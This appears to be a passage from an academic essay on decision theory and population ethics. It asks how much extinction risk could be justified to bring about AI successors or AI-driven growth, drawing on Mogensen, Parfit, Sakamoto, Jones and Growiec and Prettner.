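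No value curve can produce that pair of preferences. Moving from A to B, or from C to D, lowers the probability of the human future by 11 percentage points and raises that of the better civilization by 10. If extinction is worth nothing, preferring A to B implies that the better civilization is worth less than 1.1 times as much as the human future, and preferring D to C implies that it is worth more than that. The contradiction remains if utility is curved, because the same calculation applies to utilities. The pattern is therefore a sign of probability weighting.

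Defenders of expected utility can reply that the pattern is irrational, or that the outcomes are not really the same. Losing the million dollars you could have had for certain is more painful than losing a long shot, so getting nothing from the risky option might be worse than it looks. The second reply is weaker when the bad outcome is extinction, since nobody would be left to regret the choice.

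Small gambles can also help distinguish the two. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, and does so because her utility is concave, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. A curve that bends enough to explain caution over small sums implies absurd caution over large ones. By the same reasoning, a value curve that flattens near a hundred billion people is practically straight over a dozen, so it can't explain why someone would rather save 10 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 5 or 16. Squaring the probability of the better outcome does explain this choice, because it gives the gamble a score of only 7.75 lives.

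In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen (2023) uses an example to explain a complication. A person who squares probabilities prefers 2 units of welfare for certain to a coin-flip between 1 and 4, which scores 1.75. Suppose she instead applies the formula to all the welfare in the world, and is unsure whether the rest of the world contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent. The coin-flip now scores 5.57 and the sure thing 5.40, so she gambles. Her uncertainty about the rest of the world makes both options lotteries, so neither offers the certainty for which she was willing to accept less expected welfare.

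This effect can reverse verdicts about human survival. Mogensen examines a model by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew in which humanity has one chance in ten million of a long, miserable future and one in 100,000 of an equally long and wonderful one. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of the miserable future and divides the weight of the wonderful one by 100,000, so extinction ranks above survival even though survival has the higher expected value. When Mogensen adds a rough guess about welfare elsewhere in the universe, survival ranks higher even for someone who raises probabilities to the 21st power. Anyone who bases caution on probability weighting therefore needs to say whether they apply it to humanity's future alone or to the whole universe.

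### Counting one intuition twice

A person can have both attitudes. Suppose she values outcomes by *x*/(*x* + 1) and also squares probabilities. The secure human future then has half the value of the best outcome, so the square of the success probability has to reach one half. This puts the threshold at about 71 per cent, as in the last row of the table on growing prizes.

That figure is justified only if she has separate evidence for each attitude. Suppose her only evidence is the intuition that a guaranteed human future is as attractive as a 50 per cent chance of the best successors. If she is neutral about risk in value, the intuition implies that *c* is 1. If she squares probabilities, it implies that the human future has a quarter of the maximum value, so *c* is 3. If she set *c* at 1 because of the intuition and then also squared the probabilities, she would require a 71 per cent chance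 of success, which is more caution than her intuition supports.

The same problem arises when someone refuses to stake utopia on MacAskill and Assadi's one-in-a-thousand gamble. Her refusal limits the best future to a thousand times the value of utopia only if she maximises expected value. If she is averse to risk and squares probabilities, the limit is a million times. Asking people to compare futures that are certain would help to show how much of their reluctance is about risk.

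### Should altruists be neutral about risk?

The argument from diminishing value is not open to a common complaint about risk aversion, that it is self-indulgent in someone who is trying to do good. According to this complaint, people may be as cautious as they like with their own savings, but an impartial altruist should value a gamble at its expected moral value. A person who thinks that successors could only double the value of the human future, and who turns down a 40 per cent chance of them, is valuing the gamble in exactly this way. The critic would have to show that she is wrong about the value of the outcomes, for instance by arguing that the billionth happy planet is as good as the first. Criticisms of the Allais preferences as irrational do not apply to her either, since she does not have those preferences.

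The complaint is also hard to establish against people who are averse to risk itself. Mogensen points out that orthodox decision theory tells people to maximise expected *utility*, and on the usual interpretation it constructs utility from their preferences among gambles. An altruist's utility rises linearly with moral value only if she is already risk-neutral about moral value, which is the point in dispute.

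Natural extensions of the theory's axioms to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes even count against neutrality. They require utility to have an upper bound, because otherwise a person could prefer a gamble to every one of its possible results. Total welfare seems to have no upper bound, so a rational person's utility cannot rise in proportion to it. Mogensen sketches an S-shaped utility curve centred on a world with nothing of value. A person with this curve avoids risk when the world is good overall and seeks it when the world is bad overall.

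In practice, this does little to support caution, because the axioms do not fix where the curve must flatten. Mogensen notes that if it bends slowly enough, it may be almost straight even between human extinction and human survival. An argument for caution from pure risk aversion therefore needs the curve to level off in the right place, just as much as an argument from bounded value does.

### Taking risks on behalf of others

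Altruists may have a reason to be more careful than they would be for themselves, since other people bear the risk. In later work that Mogensen discusses, Buchak argues that when we decide for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. We don't know the attitudes of future people, so choices that mainly affect them should be very cautious. She suggests, as a rough limit, that one can reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half, so that a 50 per cent chance of the better results gets a weight of one sixth.

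If the risk function is a power of *p*, that limit corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. On the bounded curve with *c* = 1, this exponent raises the threshold for the successor gamble from 50 to 76 per cent. With linear value, it raises the threshold only to about 1 in 7,400. So if a chooser near the limit of reasonable caution valued the good at stake linearly, and the successor could produce ten billion times as much of it, she would still hand over the future for a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

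Mogensen doubts that Buchak's principle extends to future people. He imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both square probabilities and whose welfare depends on which of a hundred tickets is drawn. The first plan gives Afryea 2 units of welfare for certain and Beom-seok a 10 per cent chance of 5. The second gives Afryea an 89 per cent chance of 2, a 10 per cent chance of 5 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, gives Beom-seok an 11 per cent chance of 2, and adds a tiny bonus for each of them whatever happens. Both prefer the first plan, for the same reasons that A beats B and D beats C. Yet Mogensen arranges the tickets so that the second plan produces more total welfare whichever ticket is drawn.

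Respecting their attitudes therefore means choosing a result certain to contain less welfare. Mogensen concludes that the principle is about respect for persons and does not belong in a theory of which outcomes are better. The principle is also hard to apply to people who might never exist. A person has no level of welfare, not even zero, in an outcome where she is never born, so nobody can calculate her risk-weighted expectation.

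Most of the lives at stake in the successor gamble are of that kind. The principle applies more clearly to people who are alive now and exist under every option, many of whom would surely object to having their lives risked on an unlikely outcome. But that is a claim about what we owe them, similar to Teslo's question about consent, and it would hold even if value were linear.

### Does "how much better" mean anything apart from gambles?

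All of this assumes that outcomes have amounts of value that do not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. John Broome's *Lessons from economics* shows how contentious that is. Broome uses the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" for the assumption that utility, derived from a person's preferences among gambles, measures how good things are for that person. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli explained how a certain $100 could be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing, but he still assumed that people are neutral about risks to their own good.

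Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight. If the goodness of a day were the number of hours spent thinking about deep philosophical problems, the hypothesis would imply that one hour for certain is no better than an even chance of two hours or none. The economist Kenneth Arrow made a related point in 1951. We could square everybody's utilities and describe people as maximising the expected *square root* of the new numbers, and this would predict exactly the same choices. Choices among gambles alone therefore cannot show which set of numbers measures value.

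Something else then has to supply the measure of wellbeing. Broome suggests that one amount of wellbeing is greater than another if it counts for more when the two are weighed against each other. If a guaranteed human future is better than a coin flip between a vast civilization and extinction, the possible loss outweighs the possible gain, so we might take the loss to be the larger quantity. On that measure, pure risk aversion disappears, because when a cautious person refuses a gamble, we count the possible gain as less valuable.

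Broome calls this argument weak on its own, since it ignores the possibility that risk is itself bad. He thinks a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 makes it much stronger. Suppose the axioms of expected utility theory hold both for what is good for each person and for what is good overall, and that whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall. Harsanyi proved that overall value is then a sum of people's utilities. The same utilities that determine which gambles are better for each person therefore also determine how gains to one person trade off against losses to another, even when nothing is uncertain. Broome argues that anyone who wants some other measure of wellbeing has to explain what it is.

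The same demand applies to the value of the future. If "at most twice as good" only means "not worth gambling for at less than even odds", then saying that value has a ceiling only restates the refusal to gamble and cannot justify it. The thresholds would stay the same, but value that levels off would not really differ from utility that levels off. Probability weighting would still be distinct, because no set of utilities fits the Allais pattern.

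Bounded total utilitarianism is especially hard to distinguish from risk aversion. Its function *f* always rises with total wellbeing, so however low its upper bound, it ranks outcomes that are certain exactly as the Total View does. The two theories disagree only about gambles. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2019) emphasise in *Population Ethics under Risk* that a ranking of such outcomes doesn't settle how to rank gambles. To say that the theories also disagree about value, we need a way to compare the sizes of improvements without mentioning risk.

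Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend the older approach of explaining value before risk. Classical utilitarians such as Bentham and Edgeworth added up wellbeing without thinking about risk, so Fleurbaey and Mongin begin with an observer who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by their total wellbeing, and only then extend the ranking to lotteries. They quote Amartya Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent concept of utility that social welfare could be the sum of. Their approach keeps value and risk separate, but it assumes that the observer already has amounts of wellbeing to add.

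Alaoui and Penta offer a way to measure such amounts, at least for money. They consider how much of a second good a person would exchange for each additional sum when nothing is uncertain. The second good must add to her satisfaction independently of the money, and having more of it must not change which gambles she accepts. They prove that, under those conditions, her utility splits into the riskless value of money and an attitude to pure risk, which must be either neutral or exponential in form. An exponential attitude could matter a great deal to the successor gamble, whose threshold would be 63 per cent with linear value and a utility of 1 − *e*^(−*v*).

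Their method could be adapted to the future for someone who values more than one kind of thing. Suppose she cares about the survival of Earth's wild species for its own sake, apart from anyone's wellbeing. She might accept losing those species if that were the only way to have one unit of happy people instead of none, but refuse the same loss to go from 10 billion units to 10 billion and one. If the species matter just as much to her in both cases, these choices show, without involving any gamble, that additional wellbeing has diminishing value for her.

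A strict bounded total utilitarian can't use this test, because she recognises no second good to measure against. She must rely on direct judgements about how much better one future is than another, and theorists disagree about whether such judgements have definite content even for a single person's wellbeing. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi on the ground that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own to compare with utility. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, had considered a different defence, due to Broome and Mathias Risse, and judged it inadequate. Dietrich (2025) treats utility as a mixture of welfare and people's attitude to risks in their welfare. On his analysis, Harsanyi tacitly assumed that society should be neutral about those risks and overrule people who are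 not.

The most important judgement for the argument about successors is MacAskill and Assadi's suggestion that utopia has a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. It involves no gamble, so it is at least the right kind of evidence for diminishing value. But it is much less clear whether people can judge such a fraction without implicitly considering what they would risk to get the rest.

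## Which features of the future might have diminishing value

MacAskill and Assadi put their ceiling on total wellbeing. Most philosophers who have worked on diminishing value apply it instead to the number of people, usually for reasons largely unrelated to gambles. The difference matters a good deal for AI successors because they could outnumber us, last longer or have better lives, and a limit on the value of numbers would not limit the value of greater duration or quality of life.

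### The number of people

Suppose one population has ten people with decent lives, each with a welfare of 10, and another has 101 people who barely survive in poverty, each with a welfare of 1. Sakamoto (2024) uses this example in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* to show what is troubling about the Total View, which ranks the poor population higher because its total welfare is 101 rather than 100. The Total View implies what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The main motive for thinking that extra people add less and less value is to avoid this conclusion.

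Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons* that avoiding the conclusion requires a ceiling on total value as well as shrinking additions. If successive lives add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, enough poor lives can still exceed the value of any rival outcome, but if they add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds 2. If the same series are applied to blocks of a hundred billion people, with one block in the secure human future and 10 billion in the successor civilization, the threshold is about 4 per cent under the unlimited series and 50 per cent under the limited one.

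Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, set out principles on which population growth has more value when there are few people than when there are many. Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, describes a version called Theory X′, which multiplies average welfare by a "dampened" count of people:

*V = a × f(n)*

Here *a* is average welfare, *n* is the number of people, and *f* rises with *n* but levels off. The formula is much like the Total View when the population is small, but only the average matters when it is large. Philosophers call such theories variable value views. If we count people in hundred billions and let *f(n)* be *n*/(*n* + 1), the secure human future gets half the value that size can provide, and equally happy successors get nearly all of it. The threshold is 50 per cent, as for bounded total utilitarianism with *c* = 1.

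Parfit thought most people who accept such a limit would say that today's world, with its several billion people, has practically reached it. If so, equally happy successors would add almost no value, and the gamble would need an even higher success rate, close to 100 per cent. A limit this low is less odd for the number of people than for total wellbeing, because a world that already has enough people can still become much better if their lives improve.

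Ng would use the Total View rather than Theory X′ for impartial judgements, and he finds the Repugnant Conclusion compelling. He allows that people may give extra weight to their own interests. That would be a reason to prefer a human future, but it doesn't depend on diminishing value.

### Is a later life worth less to anyone?

The trillionth happy person presumably enjoys her life as much as the first one did. Defenders of variable value views can agree, because their claim is about how much her existence improves the world. In a world of a trillion equally happy people, the absence of any one of them, first or last, would lower the world's value by the same tiny amount.

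Parfit discusses Jan Narveson's view that happiness is good because it is good for people. Narveson denied that we benefit people by creating them, but Parfit thinks that creating people may benefit them. If so, a trillion more good lives are a trillion more benefits, each as large for its recipient as the first. Parfit observes that it is fairly easy to deny that more happiness makes an outcome better, but harder to deny that it would be better if people benefited more. Someone who thinks the value of additional good lives levels off must deny this second claim or deny that existence can be a benefit.

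### Average welfare and the Sadistic Conclusion

The Average View gives no weight to population size. Greaves and Ord write that, on this view, the continuation and expansion of humanity are matters of "relative indifference". A full average would include past people, but if they are left out, successors exactly as happy as humans would not be worth any risk, while successors ten times as happy would be worth it at a 10 per cent chance of success.

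Few philosophers accept the Average View. *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (Sider 1991) repeats Parfit's example in which Adam and Eve, each with a welfare of 100, could create a hundred people, each with a welfare of 99. This would slightly lower average welfare, so the Average View implies that it would make things worse. Variable value views avoid this result if *f* still rises steeply at a population of two.

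They still face a worse problem, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion: it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are. Sakamoto starts again with ten people at 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1, a life not worth living, lowers it only to 9. On the Average View, it is therefore better to add the person at −1. The same is true of *a* × *n*/(*n* + 1), if *n* counts single people, which gives 8.25 for adding that person and 1.80 for adding the hundred. Both additions make things worse on either view, since the original ten score 10 on the first and 9.09 on the second, but adding the hundred mildly good lives makes things much worse.

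The Average View can even count adding a miserable life as an improvement. In another of Parfit's cases, tyrants make nearly everyone's life much worse than nothing and will make any new children suffer slightly less, so having children raises the average. Mogensen reports that most population ethicists find this extremely implausible. However, when he and his colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare concrete populations, the respondents tended to approve of adding miserable people if that raised the average. When asked about it in the abstract, participants in the same study leaned mildly against it, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral.

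Changing the formula is unlikely to help much. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) proves that every member of a large family of such views implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it avoids the repugnant one. The proof assumes only that, when enough people join a population at one level of welfare, any inequality among the original members eventually stops mattering. The reason is easiest to see for Theory X′. Once *f* is nearly flat, adding many barely good lives pulls the average towards zero and adds almost no value through their number, while adding one slightly bad life barely changes the average.

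Sakamoto's theory avoids both conclusions, but in a strange way. It adds two quantities. The first is a bounded function of total welfare, with individual welfare adjusted to favour equality. The second resembles a geometric mean of everyone's welfare, and it drops to zero if even one person's welfare is zero or negative. Barely good lives score badly on the second quantity no matter how many there are, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. But one person with zero welfare can also remove much of the value of what Sakamoto calls a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people.

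He shows that this fragility is hard to remove. Suppose we require that enough extra happiness for everyone else can always make up for adding one person with zero welfare.

1. If small changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion implies that, once one such person exists, adding more makes no difference.
2. Extra happiness that makes up for one of them therefore makes up for a billion.
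3. If an equal distribution is at least as good as an unequal one with the same total, we can then spread all the welfare evenly across the whole population.

The resulting vast population of barely good lives is better than the happy population we started with, which is the Repugnant Conclusion again.

Sakamoto's theory would be much less novel when applied to the real world. Someone in history has presumably had a life with zero or negative welfare, so the second quantity is already zero, whatever we do. Only the bounded function remains, and it supports caution if it flattens in the right place. But it also ranks a large enough population of barely good lives above a smaller happy one.

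### Weighting lives by rank

Another approach lines people up by welfare and gives each place in the line less weight than the one before. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, start with the worst-off person. In its simplest form their formula is

*V = βw₁ + β²w₂ + β³w₃ + …*

where *w₁* is the lowest welfare, *w₂* the next lowest, and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. Since the weights shrink geometrically, a population of equally happy people approaches a limit as it grows.

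The motive for rank-discounting comes from conflicts between generations. Suppose everyone in history would otherwise be equally well off, and the present generation could make a sacrifice that slightly benefits every later one. Adding up welfare always favours the sacrifice if there are enough later generations, while a rule that puts the worst-off first never does. *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* calls these extremes a "tyranny of aggregation" and a "tyranny of non-aggregation". Rank-discounting allows a compromise.

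The view avoids what Asheim and Zuber call the Very Sadistic Conclusion, that for any population of terrible lives there is a worse population consisting only of good ones, but it does not avoid the ordinary Sadistic Conclusion. With *β* = 0.9, Sakamoto's ten people score 58.6. Adding the hundred people at 1 lowers this to 9.0, because the ten happy people then rank last, where their welfare hardly counts. Adding the person at −1 instead lowers it only to 51.9.

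Under rank-discounting, the value of a very large civilization depends heavily on its worst-off members. Asheim and Zuber note that copying a population many times over shifts weight towards them. Suppose we choose *β* so that a hundred billion equally happy people have half the greatest value that any number of people that happy could have. In a civilization of 10^21 successors, the worst-off hundred billion then carry half of all the weight, although they are one in 10 billion of the population. If they have a welfare of zero and everyone else is as happy as the people of the secure human future, the whole civilization is worth no more than that future, and no risk would be justified. If their lives are as bad as the others' are good, the civilization is worth nothing. Among a hundred billion humans, the same proportion would be ten people, who would make no noticeable difference.

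Sider examines the opposite ordering, which he calls geometrism. The happiest person gets full weight, and each next happiest person gets slightly less. People whose lives are worse than nothing are ranked separately. Geometrism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding a good life always improves the world and adding a bad one always makes it worse.

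The theory favours inequality. If the second person gets half the weight of the first, two people at 10 score 15, while one person at 15 and another at 1 score 15.5, despite having less total welfare. Sider prefers weights that fall more slowly, but these still favour inequality, and he rejects the theory partly for its "extreme results" about distributive justice. Ng had already shown that anyone who avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must accept either that adding good lives can make things worse even when no one else is made worse off, or that an equal population can fail to be better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

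Geometrism would also make the gamble easier to justify. With weights that fall at the same rate as before, the threshold would drop from 50 to 9 per cent if the happiest hundred billion successors were ten times as happy as humans and the other 10^21 or so were only as happy as humans.

### Length of time and variety

Parfit stated his limit on the value of numbers for a given period, and postponed the question of how many people there should ever be. A limit that applies separately to each century gives little reason for caution about successors who would last longer. If each century's value is *n*/(*n* + 1), the threshold is 50 per cent when both civilizations last equally long, but 5 per cent when the successors last ten times as long. That ratio is plausible, since Mogensen cites a projection that multicellular life on Earth will die out in roughly a billion years, and a civilization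 spread across many stars could go on well after that.

A limit for each period also makes the value of a history depend on how people are spread over time. A hundred units of happy people living in the same century would be worth 0.99, but the same people spread evenly over a hundred centuries would be worth 50, even if every life went equally well. A single limit for all of history avoids this, but then additional centuries, like additional people, eventually add little value.

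According to Sider, Hurka supported his theory by pointing out that we make great efforts to save the last few members of an endangered species because there are so few of them. This suggests that the first few members of a species matter more than additional ones, but perhaps only because they keep a distinct kind of animal in existence. If the same is true of people, the value of having more of the same kind levels off, but new kinds of minds could still add a lot. Someone who cares about variety would then want humanity to survive, but might also want AI successors to exist alongside it.

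### Size and quality

In the examples so far, the successors have mostly been as happy as the humans they replace. If they were ten times as happy, a limit on the value of population size would not make the gamble much less attractive. In the table below, everyone within a civilization is equally happy, there are 10 billion times as many successors as humans, and a failed gamble is worth nothing. Average welfare is *a*, which is 1 in the secure human future, and *n* is the population in hundreds of billions.

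| What levels off | Value | Threshold if successors are equally happy | Threshold if they are ten times as happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *an* | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| Total welfare | *an*/(*an* + 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Number of people | *a* × *n*/(*n* + 1) | 50% | 5% |
| Number of people, which counts for nothing | *a* | 100% | 10% |
| Number of people and each person's welfare, separately | *a*/(*a* + 1) × *n*/(*n* + 1) | 50% | 27.5% |

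If successors were a hundred times as happy, the threshold on the variable value view would be 0.5 per cent. The same weakness appears in Shiller's proposal to replace humans with artificial beings who have better lives, which doesn't involve expanding into space. If these beings were as numerous as humans and three times as happy, the variable value view would require only a 33 per cent chance of success, the same as if value were linear.

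A ceiling on the value of total welfare protects against both kinds of gamble but doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Bounded total utilitarianism differs from the Total View only over gambles, so it still prefers the 101 poor people to the ten who live decently. The usual motive for variable value views, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, therefore supports limiting the value of numbers but not the value of quality. If anything, it supports giving quality more weight. Parfit found it more plausible that the limit on what numbers can add rises with the quality of life than that the same limit applies at every level.

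### What could limit the value of quality?

Perhaps lives cannot get much better than those in common-sense utopia, where people are already very happy. But we can hardly know whether this holds for minds unlike ours. Mogensen describes the idea that minds made by software engineering could have kinds of experience that biological minds cannot, and so add far more good or bad to the future than animals or people do, though he notes that some will find this too speculative.

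Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, might provide a moral reason for a limit. A prioritarian applies a concave function to each person's welfare before adding the results together. If that function is a square root, and the value of having more people also levels off, successors ten times as happy need a 16 per cent chance of success instead of 5 per cent. If the function has a ceiling, as in the last row of the table, the required chance never falls below 25 per cent, however happy the successors become.

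But prioritarianism is appealing mostly because of cases where helping someone well off means neglecting someone badly off. Nobody is badly off in a successful successor civilization or in common-sense utopia, so it is less clear why making everyone's life ten times better should add so little value.

Rank-discounted views have a more technical use for a ceiling on each person's contribution. Asheim and Zuber want there to be some group of miserable people whose addition would be at least as bad as adding any number of people with good lives. Their theory guarantees this if one person's welfare can count only up to some limit. Without that limit, adding people with good but less happy lives could reduce the weight given to a few extraordinarily happy people so much that adding almost any number of miserable lives would be a smaller loss.

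Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, give defenders of variable value views another reason to want a ceiling. They imagine adding one more happy professor from a rich country today to human history, without making anyone else worse off. They also suppose that the future is enormous and full of even happier people. They expect readers to agree that adding the professor would not make the world worse. A variable value view can easily imply that it would, because in a huge population the professor's main effect is to lower average happiness.

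When Spears and Stefánsson adjust two such views until the professor does no harm, both become very close to the Total View. Suppose the choice is between 10 billion very well-off people and a larger population at 1 per cent of their welfare. On the Total View, the larger population is better once it exceeds 1 trillion. The threshold is 1.30 trillion on the adjusted version of Theory X′ and 1.13 trillion on the adjusted rank-discounted view.

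The judgement about the professor is even more damaging to the case for caution. On the formula *a* × *n*/(*n* + *c*), an extra life improves a population only if its welfare is higher than the population's existing value on that formula. If 10^21 successors were each twice as happy as the professor, *c* would have to be at least 10^21 people for adding the professor to do no harm. A secure human future of a hundred billion people as happy as the professor would then be worth a ten-billionth as much as the successor civilization, and the threshold would return to 1 in 10 billion.

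Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge that a ceiling on the value of each person's welfare would avoid their result. Enormous gains for people who are already very well off would then add no moral value, which some people may accept. But the ceiling would have to be very low. If a successor's life could count for even 1 per cent more than the professor's, *c* would still have to be a hundredth of the successor population, and the threshold would be 1 in 100 million. A cautious defender might do better to reject the judgement about the professor, arguing that nobody has reliable intuitions about adding one life to 10^21 others.

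## Economic models of AI growth and extinction risk

Economists have studied a version of the gamble in which AI either makes people much richer or kills everyone, and a planner decides how much extinction risk to accept for the wealth. In these models, each additional gain in wealth benefits a person less, and economists can use ordinary decisions about money and safety to estimate how quickly the benefit shrinks. By contrast, claims about where the value of a whole future levels off have rested mostly on intuitions about utopia.

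### The curvature of utility

Most of these models use the same formula for the utility a person gets from consuming *c* in a year (*c* is no longer the constant that set the height of the bounded curve):

*u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)*

The number *γ* is the curvature. When *γ* equals 1, the formula becomes *ū* + ln *c*. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar adds half as much to their utility as before when *γ* is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2, and an eighth as much when it is 3.

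At a curvature of 1 or below, enough consumption can raise utility past any level. Above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches *ū* but never reaches it. At a curvature of 2, for example, utility is *ū* − 1/*c*.

The constant *ū* matters because death usually has a utility of zero in these models. Without it, any curvature above 1 would give everyone alive negative utility, making them better off dead in the model. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that might veto AI development because they can't insure against losing income to it. It leaves the constant out and gives extinction a utility of zero, so a higher chance of extinction weakens the case for a veto. That is a cautious assumption for showing that households might want a veto anyway, but it would be a bad one for deciding how much extinction risk to accept.

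### When to stop a dangerous boom

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) sets the constant based on what Americans pay to stay alive. A typical figure is $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. Jones calls this ratio *v(c)* and calculates it as *u(c)* / (*u′(c)* × *c*), where *u′(c)* is the utility of one more dollar.

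Suppose that each year of running an advanced AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* and has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. For every future year of life, running the AI for one more year adds *g* years' worth of consumption and brings a chance *δ* of losing something worth *v(c)* years' consumption. The planner should continue as long as the gain is larger than the expected loss, and stop when

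*v(c) = g / δ*

The size of the population and the length of the future don't appear because they multiply both sides equally.

If growth is 10 per cent and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. This ratio starts at six and rises as people grow richer. They have more to lose by dying, and each dollar matters less to them, so they would give up more dollars for the same safety. If the curvature of utility is 1, the ratio is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, and it reaches ten only when people are 55 times as rich as today. If the curvature is 2, the ratio is 7*c* − 1 and reaches ten when they are 57 per cent richer.

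| Curvature | Rise in consumption | Years of AI growth | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and planners with any of these curvatures refuse to start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". At a curvature of 1, doubling the yearly risk changes the planner's choice from accepting a 33 per cent chance of human extinction to accepting none, so the 33 per cent figure is unreliable.

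Jones also points out that rich and poor people will judge the risk differently. At a curvature of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times her annual consumption. She would accept even the 2 per cent yearly risk until she was about 70 per cent richer. Most people consume less than the average American, so a planner representing everyone in the world could be much less cautious than these results suggest.

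### Infinite wealth

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. With AI, it grows by 10 per cent, unless everyone dies immediately. The highest acceptable risk is 35 per cent at a curvature just above 1, 4.9 per cent at 2 and 1.9 per cent at 3.

Jones then assumes that success brings infinite consumption immediately. At a curvature of 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction becomes acceptable, a result Jones finds unappealing. The highest acceptable risk rises only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent at a curvature of 2, and from 1.9 to 2.6 per cent at 3.

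The 7.1 per cent is half of one seventh. An average American today has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth would add one seventh of the ceiling. Ordinary growth would gradually add the same amount, but discounting for time halves the value of that gain. AI therefore adds one fourteenth of the most that life could be worth, which justifies a one-in-fourteen risk of losing everything. If consumption were never going to grow without AI, the acceptable risk would be one in seven.

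The threshold probability of success for this gamble is 93 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the secure human future had half of the maximum value. Jones's calibration implies that comfortable people already get most of the value that consumption can provide.

If utility has a ceiling, a planner who cares more about the distant future becomes even more cautious about AI. Ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to that ceiling, so AI mainly gets them there sooner. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk of extinction.

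### Longer lives

The exception is an AI that also helps people live longer. If success halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years. With 10 per cent growth, the acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent at a curvature of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent at 3. Extra years of life are not subject to the diminishing value of consumption, because each one is another year at a high standard of living.

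Most of this acceptable risk comes from longer lives rather than greater wealth. Halving the death rate raises discounted life expectancy from 50 years to about 67. A three-in-four chance of 67 years is as good as 50 years for certain, so longer lives alone would justify a 25 per cent risk.

Jones gives a simpler example without discounting. If the same number of people are born each year and each of them lives twice as long, the world eventually has twice as many people, and a utilitarian would accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction for that change. The example depends on the population doubling. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births and the total amount of life would stay the same. Someone who cared only about that total would then accept no risk of extinction for longer lives.

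*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models discounting from the perspectives of an individual and of total welfare. When an individual weighs her own future, her risk of dying and humanity's risk of extinction both reduce the weight of later years. In a measure of total welfare, births offset individual deaths, but nothing offsets extinction. The longevity exception is therefore strongest for people who expect to receive the extra years themselves. On an impartial view, it is largely an argument about population size, and it weakens if the value of additional people levels off. On the bounded curve that gives the original population half of the maximum value, doubling the population would justify a risk of 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if value were proportional to population.

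Each extra year of life may also be worth less to the person living it than the year before, as in Bostrom's mildly concave curve. The health studies behind that curve model the value of a lifespan as its length raised to a power, usually between 0.65 and 0.85, which corresponds to a curvature of 0.15 to 0.35. At a curvature of 0.26, doubling a lifespan raises its value by only about two-thirds. These curves are consistent with the fact that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying now.

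Curvature this mild has little effect on Jones's exception. Applied to the rise from 50 to 67 discounted years, it lowers the acceptable risk from 25 to 19 per cent. Someone who thinks a life is complete at about seventy would reject the gamble at a much lower risk. Bostrom replies that this idea probably reflects the frailty and losses of old age, which successful AI medicine would prevent.

### Much lower limits from a similar curve

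Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same family of curves and get far stricter results. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year would require this AI to take over the main decisions too, because waiting for people would slow everything down. Their model is therefore closer to a handover than Jones's is.

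Their planner compares this with a human-run economy that grows by 1.75 per cent a year with no extinction risk from AI. If the AI's goals are wrong from the start, everyone dies immediately. The second column of the table shows the highest chance of that the planner would accept, with 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate. The last column repeats the calculation with Jones's assumption that a year of life is worth six years' consumption.

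| Curvature | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
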